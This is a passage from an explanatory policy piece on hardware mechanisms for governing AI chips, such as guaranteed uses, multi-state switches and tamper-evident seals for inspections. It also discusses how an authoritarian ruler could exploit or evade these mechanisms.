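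- **Guaranteed uses.** Chips without a licence keep running approved models or working in small clusters. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights".

Each of these measures also protects a ruler who abuses power. Reports do not stop him, and general rules may not cover what he does. A guarantee that protected a university's small cluster from foreign pressure would also protect a small cluster that secret police used to read people's messages. The guaranteed uses would also be hard to revise, since an owner could refuse any update that removed them.

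### Chips without locks

None of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 has a built-in switch that several states control. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms will keep growing while the mechanisms are being developed, so they favour methods that can be added to hardware already in use.

Some checks could start sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a monitoring system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and work with existing AI chips. The system relies on guards, access controls and inspections to make sure the equipment is connected properly. For tamper-evident enclosures, Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and cameras like those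 inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They think a version could be ready in one to three years.

These methods work only at sites that the inspectors know about and can enter. A ruler who had taken over a country could break the seals and send the inspectors home. That would at least warn other governments, which could stop selling him new chips, though he could keep using the ones he had.
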